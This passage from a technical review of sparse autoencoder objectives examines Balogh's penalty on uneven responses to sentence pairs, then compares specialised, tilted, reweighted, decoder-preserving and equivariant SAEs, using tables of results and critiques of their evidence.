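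| Families | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.056 | 0.130 | 0.132 |
| Familiar kinds, new sentences | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| New kinds | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.040 |

The gains on unseen families are between a fifth and a half of those on the training families, so the SAEs did not simply memorise their 600 pairs. But new kinds of change gained more than familiar ones on every model, the opposite of what one would expect if the SAEs had learned something specific about negation or severity. The pattern looks more like a general amplification of small edits, although the new and familiar kinds may also have started from different levels. Some of the new kinds, such as rewriting a quantity in another format, may not change the meaning.

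### Real radiology reports

OpenI is a public collection of chest X-ray reports. Balogh made pairs from it such as "There is a small pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion", and measured the lower tail on two models without further training:

| Change | GPT-2: Standard → V-regularised | Qwen 2.5: Standard → V-regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.0157 → 0.0200 | 0.0298 → 0.0397 |
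| Left or right | 0.0024 → 0.0034 | 0.0034 → 0.0043 |
| Severity | 0.0044 → 0.0077 | 0.0117 → 0.0153 |
| Anatomical direction | 0.0017 → 0.0025 | 0.0021 → 0.0027 |

All eight values rose by at least a quarter, and the confidence intervals for the gains all exclude zero. But the responses are still tiny. In the hardest Qwen pairs, replacing "left" with "right" moves the V-regularised code by about 0.4% of its length. The average gains, 0.0023 on GPT-2 and 0.0037 on Qwen, are 3–4% of the gains on the training families, even though all four kinds of change have a counterpart in training.

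The penalty directly rewards evenness, but little of it carried over. V_Gini for negation on Qwen fell only from 0.427 to 0.424, and the largest drop on GPT-2 was from 0.644 to 0.588.

The Qwen gains also depend on measuring the response as a ratio. On the pairs with the weakest responses in the Standard SAE, the plain distance between the two codes fell for negation and for left and right, and did not clearly change for the other two kinds. The relative response still rose because the codes had become shorter. On GPT-2, the plain distance rose for all four kinds. Balogh therefore describes the radiology result as a relative gain only.

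On Qwen there was a cost too. The reconstruction error on the clinical pairs, as a share of the size of the activations, went from 0.006–0.008 to 0.040–0.044, while the error on ordinary web text stayed about the same. A likely reason is that the reconstruction term covers only ordinary text. The penalty changes the codes of the paired sentences, and nothing in the loss checks that those codes still rebuild their activations. Adding the paired sentences to the reconstruction batch would be an easy fix to try. (The web-text score may also hide some damage if one dominant direction inflates it, which Balogh did not test.)

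### What probes could read

The method's best result is for a negation probe on Qwen, tested on sentence templates it had not been trained on. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 on the raw activations, 0.85 on the Standard code, and 0.91 on the V-regularised code. The Standard SAE had lost part of a distinction present in the language model's activations, and the penalty recovered about 40% of the lost AUROC.

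Balogh looked more closely at 78 negation pairs on Qwen, again keeping the templates for training and testing apart. The 16 pairs with the weakest responses in the Standard SAE formed one group and the other 62 a second. The margin is how strongly the probe favours the right answer:

| Pairs | Errors: Standard | Errors: V-regularised | Margin: Standard | Margin: V-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
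| 16 weakest | 1 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.357 |
| Other 62 | 7 | 2 | 0.590 | 0.575 |

Pairs with weak responses had lower margins, which supports using a weak response as a warning sign. But they did not have more errors, and most of the improvement was in the other, larger group, where the penalty had less to repair. Balogh found no significant change in errors in either group. The reported p-value of 0.18 for the larger group implies that the penalty corrected all seven errors there and introduced two new ones. Over all 78 pairs, it corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the two codes were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

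Probes for other properties, and for negation in a separate run, got worse:

| What the probe reads | Model | AUROC, Standard code | Change with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose value | GPT-2 | 1.00 | −0.099 |
| | Gemma 2 | 1.00 | −0.039 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.156 |
| Severity, after a run focused on severity | GPT-2 | about 0.92 | −0.156 |
| | Gemma 2 | about 1.00 | −0.061 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | about 0.97 | −0.017 |
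| Negation, after a run on negation alone | Qwen 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.19 |

The last row comes from the paired experiment in which the two SAEs differed only in the penalty. The penalty made the responses to negation almost perfectly even, but the AUROC for negation fell from 1.00 to 0.81.

On the radiology reports, a negation probe did no better with the penalty than without it. The lower tail of the left–right probe's margins fell by 0.075 on Gemma (confidence interval −0.163 to −0.012), while the changes on GPT-2 and Qwen were small and could be zero. Balogh also tried a targeted repair of the left–right direction. It moved the direction as intended but did not measurably improve the probe.

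### Does a lack of headroom explain the failures?

Balogh explains these results by arguing that the penalty can only help where the Standard code has lost information that the activations contain. A dose, for example, appears as a digit in the text, and the Standard code already preserves it perfectly. To test this explanation, Balogh generated artificial data in which a probe scored above 0.99 on the inputs but below 0.95 on the Standard code. On this data, the penalty raised the AUROC by 0.016, with a standard error of about the same size. As Balogh made the distinction stronger, the Standard code approached a perfect score and the gain disappeared.

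Where the Standard code already scores 1.00, the V-regularised code can't score higher. That is a good explanation for the missing gains, but it doesn't explain why the V-regularised code scores only 0.81.

It is also hard to predict where there is room for improvement. The Standard SAE on Qwen scored 0.85 on negation in one test and 1.00 in another. The tests used different SAEs and sentences, so both scores may be right for their own settings, but "negation on Qwen" is evidently too coarse a category to predict whether the penalty will help. Balogh also searched for a number task that Qwen itself does poorly on and concluded that none had clear room for improvement. The model's accuracy was 0.58 on the easy pairs and 0.87 on pairs designed as traps. If each question had two options, 0.58 is close to chance, which looks more like a problem with the test than a sign that the model has mastered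 the task.

The losses more likely occur because the response measures how far a code moves but not in which direction. Suppose two sentences have codes of equal length. In the Standard SAE, negating the first sentence raises latent 1 by 1, and negating the second raises the same latent by 3. These responses have a V_Gini of 0.25, but a probe that reads latent 1 works for both. Now suppose negation raises latent 1 by 2 in the first sentence and latent 2 by 2 in the second. V_Gini is 0, the best possible value, but a probe trained on the first sentence fails on the second. Balogh did not study individual latents, so whether this happened in the trained SAEs is unknown.

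Evening out responses may itself be harmful for doses. If every change in dose moves the code equally far, a change from 3 to 4 looks as large as one from 3 to 80, and the distance between two codes no longer reflects the difference between the doses.

### Meaningful changes and harmless ones

An SAE that amplifies every edit would pass most of the distance tests. One test checks for this by measuring, as an AUROC, how often a meaningful change moves the code further than a harmless rewording does. The AUROC rose by 0.037 on Gemma and 0.048 on Qwen, but fell by 0.010 on GPT-2 (interval −0.049 to 0.024). This interval treats the choice of families as fixed. When Balogh resampled the families to allow for other choices, the interval for Qwen stayed above zero (0.007 to 0.091), but the interval for Gemma included zero (−0.014 to 0.087).

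This is probably the strongest evidence for the method after the negation probe, because the loss contains no such comparison. But the paper gives only the differences, so it is unclear how well either SAE separates meaningful changes from harmless ones.

The choice of training families works against this separation. Two of the original six are synonyms and typos, and the penalty treats them the same as negation. In the single-run comparison on Gemma, the average response to typos more than tripled after training and overtook the response to negation. Balogh says users must choose the families for their own task, so a hospital could leave out synonyms and typos. That seems reasonable, but Balogh included both in the main experiments and counted a larger response to a synonym as a success.

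Other researchers treat a change in a latent's response under rewording as a defect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts similar to those that make a latent fire. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to fire on the new texts, even though human raters confirmed the similarity. Average sensitivity, meaning how reliably latents fire on such texts, fell as SAEs became wider.

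Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stay active when the input is paraphrased. Latents that fire on 0.5–5% of inputs did so 64.5% of the time when k was 32, but only 49.7% when k was 128. Width made little difference when they varied it separately from k. The larger k improved reconstruction, but it also left activations closer together around the cutoff below which TopK discards latents, so a small shift could push a latent below it.

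Their remedy is a loss term on pairs, like Balogh's, but with the opposite purpose:

average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B)) over the latents i active on the original

Here aᵢ is latent i's pre-activation on the paraphrase, B is a soft average of the pre-activations ranked just below the cutoff, and γ is the margin by which aᵢ should exceed B. The term is zero for a latent that is far enough above the cutoff. On 856 texts not used to choose the method, adding the term raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The benefit was much smaller on Qwen (0.929 to 0.946) and absent on Gemma.

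The two aims are compatible in principle. The latents for what a sentence claims should change under negation and stay the same under paraphrase, while latents for wording can do the reverse. But a single distance over the whole code adds up the changes in both kinds of latent. An objective that rewarded large responses to negation and small responses to paraphrase would come closer to what a user wants.

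Huang and colleagues also compared their loss with seven other loss terms. On the texts they used for development, their loss raised sensitivity by 12.3 percentage points. A term that rewarded overall agreement between the active latents of the two texts raised it by 7.1 points, while one that widened the gap at the cutoff everywhere lowered it by 15.6 points and quadrupled the error. Balogh's study compares evening out raw responses with evening out gains, but not with simpler uses of the same pairs, such as raising any response below a fixed minimum. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from training on pairs, and the Gini coefficient may add little.

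### A weak test of the rival objectives

The SAEs in the comparison of objectives had about 300 to 1,440 active latents on an average input, far more than the 30 to 60 that Google recommends for most tasks in Gemma Scope 2. JumpReLU and the description-length SAE were about as dense as the others, although they are meant to represent an activation with few latents.

Such dense codes are also harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B at several sparsity settings. For those trained on 500 million tokens, the automated interpretability score fell from 0.85 at an L0 of 84 to 0.79 at 271 and 0.71 at 1,290.

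Density may explain why JumpReLU and description length gave almost the same responses as the Standard SAE. If a third of the latents are active on every input, a threshold or a penalty per bit has removed very little. In a sparse code, a small change in the input can switch whole latents on or off, so the responses could be much stronger or much more uneven. The Gemma SAEs were the sparsest and showed the same pattern as the others, which is some evidence that the pattern holds in sparser codes. Still, the experiment does not show how these objectives respond at an L0 of 50 or 100, where people normally use them.

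The description-length result is particularly hard to judge because the paper gives neither the formula nor the weight of its penalty. From the paper alone, readers can't tell whether description length has no effect on the responses or the penalty was too weak to matter. Balogh has published the training code, so others can check the formula and weight.

### How much data an SAE needs

Each SAE in Balogh's main comparison was trained on 5,000 batches of 64 ordinary activations, or 320,000 in total. Ghosh and colleagues studied how much data is enough by training four types of SAE on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations from three language models. Even the smallest of these amounts is about 16 times what Balogh used.

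They found that reconstruction needs surprisingly little data. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 80 active latents, the share of the model's predictive performance that survived reconstruction was 0.979 after 5 million activations and 0.987 after 500 million. Individual latents took much longer to settle. They counted a latent as matched if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the 500-million SAE:

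| Training activations | BatchTopK, matched | ReLU, matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A looser criterion shows that the small SAEs were not simply random. After 5 million activations, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents had encoder and decoder directions that both matched the same latent in the larger SAE, though often with low similarity. One latent in a small ReLU SAE was labeled as the word "average", while its counterpart in the larger SAE was labeled as mathematical formatting.

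With more data, automated interpretability scores showed no consistent trend, and absorption sometimes got worse. In the sparsest of the ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents, absorption rose from 0.41 to 0.52 between the smallest and largest budgets. The paper's theoretical guarantee that a smaller sample leads to the same latents also requires strong conditions, including that the loss has a single best dictionary and that training finds it.

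For Balogh's claims, 320,000 activations may therefore be enough to measure distances between codes, since properties of the whole code seem to settle early, but nobody has shown this for so small a sample. That many activations is almost certainly too few to interpret individual latents.

The choice of training data also affects results. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations far apart from one another instead of sampling at random, interpretability scores rose in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. In Balogh's study, only the V-regularised SAEs saw the paired sentences in training, so a fairer comparison would include those sentences in every SAE's reconstruction batch.

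### Gains, conflicting figures and replication

Whether the penalty reduces blind spots depends on the measure. If a blind spot is a distinction that the language model represents and the SAE loses, the natural measure is the gain (the response relative to the change in the activation). The penalty made the weakest gains even weaker. Balogh presents responses and gains as complementary measures and leaves the choice to the user.

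The figures for number swaps on Gemma are also inconsistent. In one passage, V_Gini falls from 0.287 to 0.004 while the average response barely changes, from 0.073 to 0.075. In the tables that compare objectives, V_Gini falls only from 0.305 to 0.156, and the average response rises from 0.093 to 0.236. The figures may come from different training runs, but the paper does not say so. They support different accounts of what the penalty does. In the first, it raises the weak responses but leaves the average about the same, while in the second it raises responses overall but leaves them uneven. Balogh calls the single-run tables descriptive and bases the main claims on the three-seed runs, which this conflict does not affect.

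No independent group seems to have published a replication yet. One would take little work or compute, since the code and evaluation data are public and the original experiments ran on a single Apple GPU. The most informative replication would train every objective at an L0 below 100, let all of them reconstruct the paired sentences, and report how well probes separate negations from paraphrases before and after the penalty.

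## Other objectives aimed at a named gap: rare concepts, weak features and chosen readouts

Balogh's penalty on uneven responses covers only the kinds of change for which someone has written sentence pairs. Other researchers have changed the objective to close other gaps, but their methods also require the user to supply sample texts on a subject, a weight for each entry of the activation, or a set of properties that should stay readable.

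### Training on one subject

Training favours frequent features, so the simplest way to capture a rare concept is to train on text where it is common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned general SAEs on a single subject and called the results specialised SAEs.

The physics experiment started with only 9,200 tokens from physics papers. A search for similar text in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, supplied 13.9 million tokens. An SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B was then fine-tuned on this text for 1,000 steps. The loss was the usual one, with an L1 penalty, so only the data were new.

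They compared several ways of searching. BM25 looks for shared words, while dense retrieval compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A third method, TracIn, scores each candidate text by

∇L(candidate) · ∇L(seed)

where ∇L is the gradient of the SAE's loss and the seed is the original physics sample. If the product is positive, a small training step on the candidate also lowers the loss on the seed. Muhamed and colleagues first used one of the other two methods to discard 99% of the collection, then ranked the rest by this score.

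At equal L0, Gemma predicted physics text best when it ran on reconstructions from SAEs whose training data was selected with TracIn. Dense retrieval was close behind, followed by BM25, and an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection came last. BM25 did much worse on physics instructions, which are formatted differently from the papers. Training repeatedly on the small seed sample also improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, so a small sample works better as a query for finding training data than as the training data.

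O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on only medical questions and answers. Their SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens and explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope's, which were trained on billions. They formatted all the examples the same way so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for text structure, which may account for part of the gain.

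Specialising can damage an SAE elsewhere. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, fine-tuned an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on United Nations debates and measured explained variance on both debates and general web text:

| SAE | Debates | General text | L0 on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.693 | 0.719 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned on debates | 0.850 | 0.515 | 81 |
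| Original plus a second SAE | 0.774 | 0.719 | 50 |

The last row is their own method. They freeze the original SAE and train a small second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict what the first one misses:

‖e − ê‖², with e = x − x̂

The two outputs are then added. This gives up about half of the gain on debates but does not worsen results on general text. It helped most where the original was weakest. On Russian text, explained variance rose from 0.455 to 0.725.

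### Giving hard examples more weight

Some concepts are rare even within physics. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted risk minimisation, which replaces the average loss over a batch with

(1/t) log(average of e^(tLᵢ))

Here Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on example i, and t is the tilt. In the gradient, each example gets a weight proportional to e^(tLᵢ), so examples with a high loss count for more. Suppose a batch has two examples, with losses of 1 and 3:

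| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight on the harder example |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.93 | almost 1 |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. At 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 below the highest in the batch gets less than 1% of the weight of the highest-loss example, so each training step depends almost entirely on that one example.

An example can have a high loss without containing a rare concept. The loss includes an L1 penalty, so a token with a massive activation could have the highest loss just because that activation is large. Anyone using a large tilt should probably exclude such tokens or normalise them first.

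In a small test on a model trained on children's stories, with an SAE of only 64 latents, the tilt lowered the largest error and slightly raised the average error, as its formula suggests. Errors on rare tokens became smaller and less variable.

Recall of rare concepts is harder to measure without a list of concepts. Muhamed and colleagues took the ten tokens that each latent's direction promotes most in the model's output, then measured the share of rare tokens in physics papers that appeared in at least one latent's top ten. This share was clearly higher after fine-tuning on retrieved physics text than on the whole collection, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms.

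The evidence for the tilt is weaker. In that comparison, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens covered by the tilted SAEs, but each SAE's curve was scaled so that its total coverage equalled 1, so the tilted SAEs may not have covered more rare tokens in total. Promoting a token in the output is also only a proxy for firing when the concept appears.

The tilt did make latents easier to explain. In an automated interpretability test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tilted SAEs scored higher than the baseline, while specialised SAEs without the tilt did not. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the higher scores to broader latents, which they say are better for detecting a concept but worse for controlling it precisely.

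The language model's predictions were about as accurate with the tilted SAEs as with the untilted ones only within a narrow range of L0 (85–100 for physics and 100–140 for toxic text), and were less accurate outside it. Large tilts can also make training slower and numerically unstable.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested specialised SAEs on a practical task. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, as it processed short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

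They then switched off the SAE latents that contributed most to detecting gender. To make the specialised SAEs, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Edited with general SAEs | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Edited with specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 88.5% |
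| General SAEs, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, then retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The specialised SAEs raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.5 percentage points. But retraining the edited classifier on the same biased data reduced this lead to half a point, and retraining takes little compute because the classifier is linear. The lead after retraining was larger when the general SAEs were cut to an eighth of their width. The worst group then scored 88.5% with specialised SAEs and 57.1% with general ones.

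This is good evidence for fine-tuning on relevant text, especially when a general SAE is narrow. We can learn little from it about rare concepts, because gender is a common concept and these SAEs were trained without the tilt. The researchers also chose which latents to remove using balanced, labelled data, which someone with only the biased data would not have.

### Features that share dimensions

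A common feature can also go missing if it shares dimensions with others. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed this in a simplified setting. The activation is x = Wf, where f lists the true sizes of the features and the columns of W are their directions. The SAE uses one matrix V for both encoding and decoding, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty:

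z = ReLU(Vx)

x̂ = Vᵀz

Their main theorem covers features whose directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. It states that if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, its loss is lowest when the latents point exactly along the features. The code is then

z = ReLU(WᵀWf)

Each latent therefore picks up its own feature minus some interference from the features that share its dimensions. Cui and colleagues give two examples:

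| Arrangement | True sizes | SAE's code |
|---|---|---|
| One feature alone, two in opposite directions | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three features at 120° in a plane | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

In the first example, the strongest feature shrinks to a fifth of its size, the next strongest vanishes, and the weakest now looks like the strongest. If features are so rare that two never appear together, they don't interfere and the SAE recovers them all.

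Much of this loss happens before the SAE receives the activation. In the first example, true sizes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation. In the second, sizes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. A better encoder could have found these sizes, so the SAE causes some of the loss in the second example.

The theorem is also wrong for wider SAEs. In the second example, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly, while the three latents along the features leave a squared error of 0.03 on the input in the table. The proof shows that the errors average to zero, which doesn't guarantee the smallest squared error. A sparsity penalty might rule out the four-latent solution, but the theorem assumes no such penalty.

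Cui and colleagues propose weighting the error in each entry of the activation:

sum over i of γᵢ²(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

They recommend smaller weights γᵢ for entries that many features share, because low error on those entries doesn't reliably show that the features are right. With a weight of 0.5, an error of 0.2 adds 0.01 to the loss, compared with 0.04 at a weight of 1. Changing the weights can't help in their first example, where the reconstruction is exact and the loss is zero for any weights. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also notes that exact reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct latent values, and proposes a consistency penalty on the code.

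Since nobody knows how many features share each entry in a real network, Cui and colleagues estimate it from the variance:

γᵢ = sᵢ^α

where sᵢ is the variance and α is a setting. They assume that a high variance means few features. In their own first example, the opposite is true. The entry shared by two independent features has twice the variance of the entry with one, so it would get the larger weight. In a language model with massive activations, weights based on the activation's variance would also make the dominant direction count for even more.

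The weighted loss still did well in tests. On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, it recovered the features' true sizes better when many were present at once, with similar reconstruction error. Cui and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers. With α = 1, automated interpretability scores rose on every layer, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, with an average gain of 3.8. With α = 0.5, the average gain was about 1.4 points, and scores fell slightly on two layers.

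It is unclear why this works, since the variance rule doesn't follow from the theory. The description of the Pythia experiment is also unclear, because it takes the variance from the SAE's latents but assigns the weights to the entries of the activation, which are far fewer. Automated interpretability is a weak measure of whether features were recovered, as Korznikov and colleagues found with their nearly random decoder. The weights may make latents easier to describe without recovering the features that had vanished.

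On a vision network, the measure was the share of the images that activate a latent most strongly that belong to one class. This measure also improved, but the weights in the main test were derived from it. The improvement is more convincing because it persisted when the weights were based on variance instead.

### Keeping properties readable

Two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error and L0 but lose different information. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both use one latent per token and have a total squared error of 0.25, but one makes a property of the first token harder to read, while the other does this to the second token.

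Decoder-preserving SAEs, which appeared in July 2026, add a term to the loss for this difference. "Decoder" here means a linear readout that predicts some property from the activations, and has nothing to do with the SAE's own decoder. The readout comes from ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of X are the activations of a group of tokens, and y lists the property's value for each token, the predictions are K_X y, with

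K_X = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹

where τ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. With τ = 1, a readout trained to output 1 for the first token and 0 for the second gives 0.5 for the first token on the original activations. It gives 0.2 on the first SAE's reconstructions and 0.5 on the second's. Without the penalty, a newly fitted readout could simply double its weight and make up for the smaller activation.

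The added term measures how much the predictions change when the reconstructions X̂ replace the activations:

‖K_X − K_X̂‖² / ‖K_X‖²

This treats all possible properties equally. To protect chosen properties, the user can put them in the columns of a matrix Y and penalise ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖² instead. The loss still needs the reconstruction error because rotating all the activations together leaves K_X unchanged but makes them unusable by the language model.

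The new term also reduces the advantage of large directions. Suppose leaving out one direction would add 100 to the squared error and leaving out another would add 4. With τ = 1, the readout penalties are (100/101)² = 0.98 and (4/5)² = 0.64. The larger direction still takes priority, but if the user doubles the weight on properties along the smaller one, its penalty rises to 1.28 and it takes priority instead. This calculation is exact only for a simpler compression that keeps a fixed number of directions. In tests with a sparse code on artificial data, the term reduced distortion of the chosen family of readouts by 24–27%, and it also protected new combinations of the chosen properties.

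On GPT-2 small, the developers treated all properties equally. They trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents and an average of 32 active in each SAE. The two SAEs in a pair started from the same weights and were trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order. The new term lowered readout distortion on unseen text by 10.6%, 10.8% and 11.4% in the three pairs, with almost identical reconstruction error.

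Of 4,096 randomly chosen readouts, about two thirds improved noticeably and about a tenth got noticeably worse. Which ones improved varied almost randomly between training runs, so a user who cares about one particular property can't count on this version to protect it.

On ordinary web text, the language model's predictions were slightly closer to its original ones with the new reconstructions than with those from ordinary SAEs. But on a test where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower.

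The gain also did not lead to better individual latents. On Pythia-160M, the developers compared one SAE trained with the new term and one trained without it on 113 concept tasks, using probes limited to five latents. Averaged over 60 families of related tasks, AUROC was 0.004 lower with the term (confidence interval −0.007 to −0.001). Probes on the full code or the full reconstruction performed about equally well for both SAEs. With only one pair, the small drop could be specific to that training run, but there is no sign that the term concentrates concepts in fewer latents.

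The term made each training step about 21% slower, not counting the time to run the language model. A weight eight times as large cut distortion by 24% but raised reconstruction error by 7%. The developers also tried the term with JumpReLU, but L0 missed its target and about half the latents died, so its effect on JumpReLU SAEs is unknown.

### Known symmetries

In scientific data, the user may know in advance which changes leave a property alone. A molecule keeps the same atoms when it rotates, for example. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained SAEs on small image networks and used rotations by 90° as the specification. The SAE receives the activation of a rotated image and must rebuild that of the unrotated one:

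‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(gᵖx)))‖²

Here ψ gives the network's activation, E and D are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and gᵖ rotates image x by p quarter turns. A separate matrix M, applied p times, converts the result back to the activation of the rotated image. This single matrix explained 98.7% of the variance in how the activations change.

The code is meant to ignore rotation, the opposite of what Balogh's penalty would reward if rotations were one of its families. Across 180 tasks, such as detecting a shape in a given position or orientation, probes on the new SAE's reconstructions generally beat those on ordinary TopK SAEs. Probes on its code did well at detecting shapes but, as expected, worse on tasks that depend on rotation. The reconstruction formula takes the number of turns as given, which may have helped the probes on reconstructions with those rotation tasks. The method also reconstructed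 less well for a given sparsity, and the images contained only simple shapes.

### How far the gains reach

| Method | What the user supplies | Results beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised SAE | Sample texts | Gains carry over to another format in the same subject; full fine-tuning can damage general text |
| Tilted risk | A tilt, along with the sample texts | Easier explanations, but higher average error |
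| Reweighted loss | A weight for each entry | Easier explanations; recovery in language models unknown |
| Decoder-preserving SAE | Chosen readouts, or all equally | Gains reach new combinations of chosen readouts, but not small sets of latents |
| Equivariant SAE | A known transformation | Code loses information about that transformation |

Gains mostly extend to things closely related to what the user specified. This helps a hospital that knows it cares about medical text, but is less useful to an auditor looking for concepts nobody has thought of. The versions that need the least specification also give the weakest guarantees, because a tilted loss can favour any hard example and treating all readouts equally doesn't protect any particular one.

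BeFOND replaces the trained encoder and changes how the dictionary learns, and it doesn't require a chosen subject or list of properties. On Gemma 2 2B, Vafaii and colleagues found that BeFOND trained on about 6 million tokens matched a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width trained on 8 billion, when each probe used one latent. When they widened the dictionary from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, BeFOND's accuracy on these probes rose by 0.018, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka gained about 0.006. The methods differed less with five latents per probe. The evidence that BeFOND helps with rare features in particular still comes only from synthetic data.
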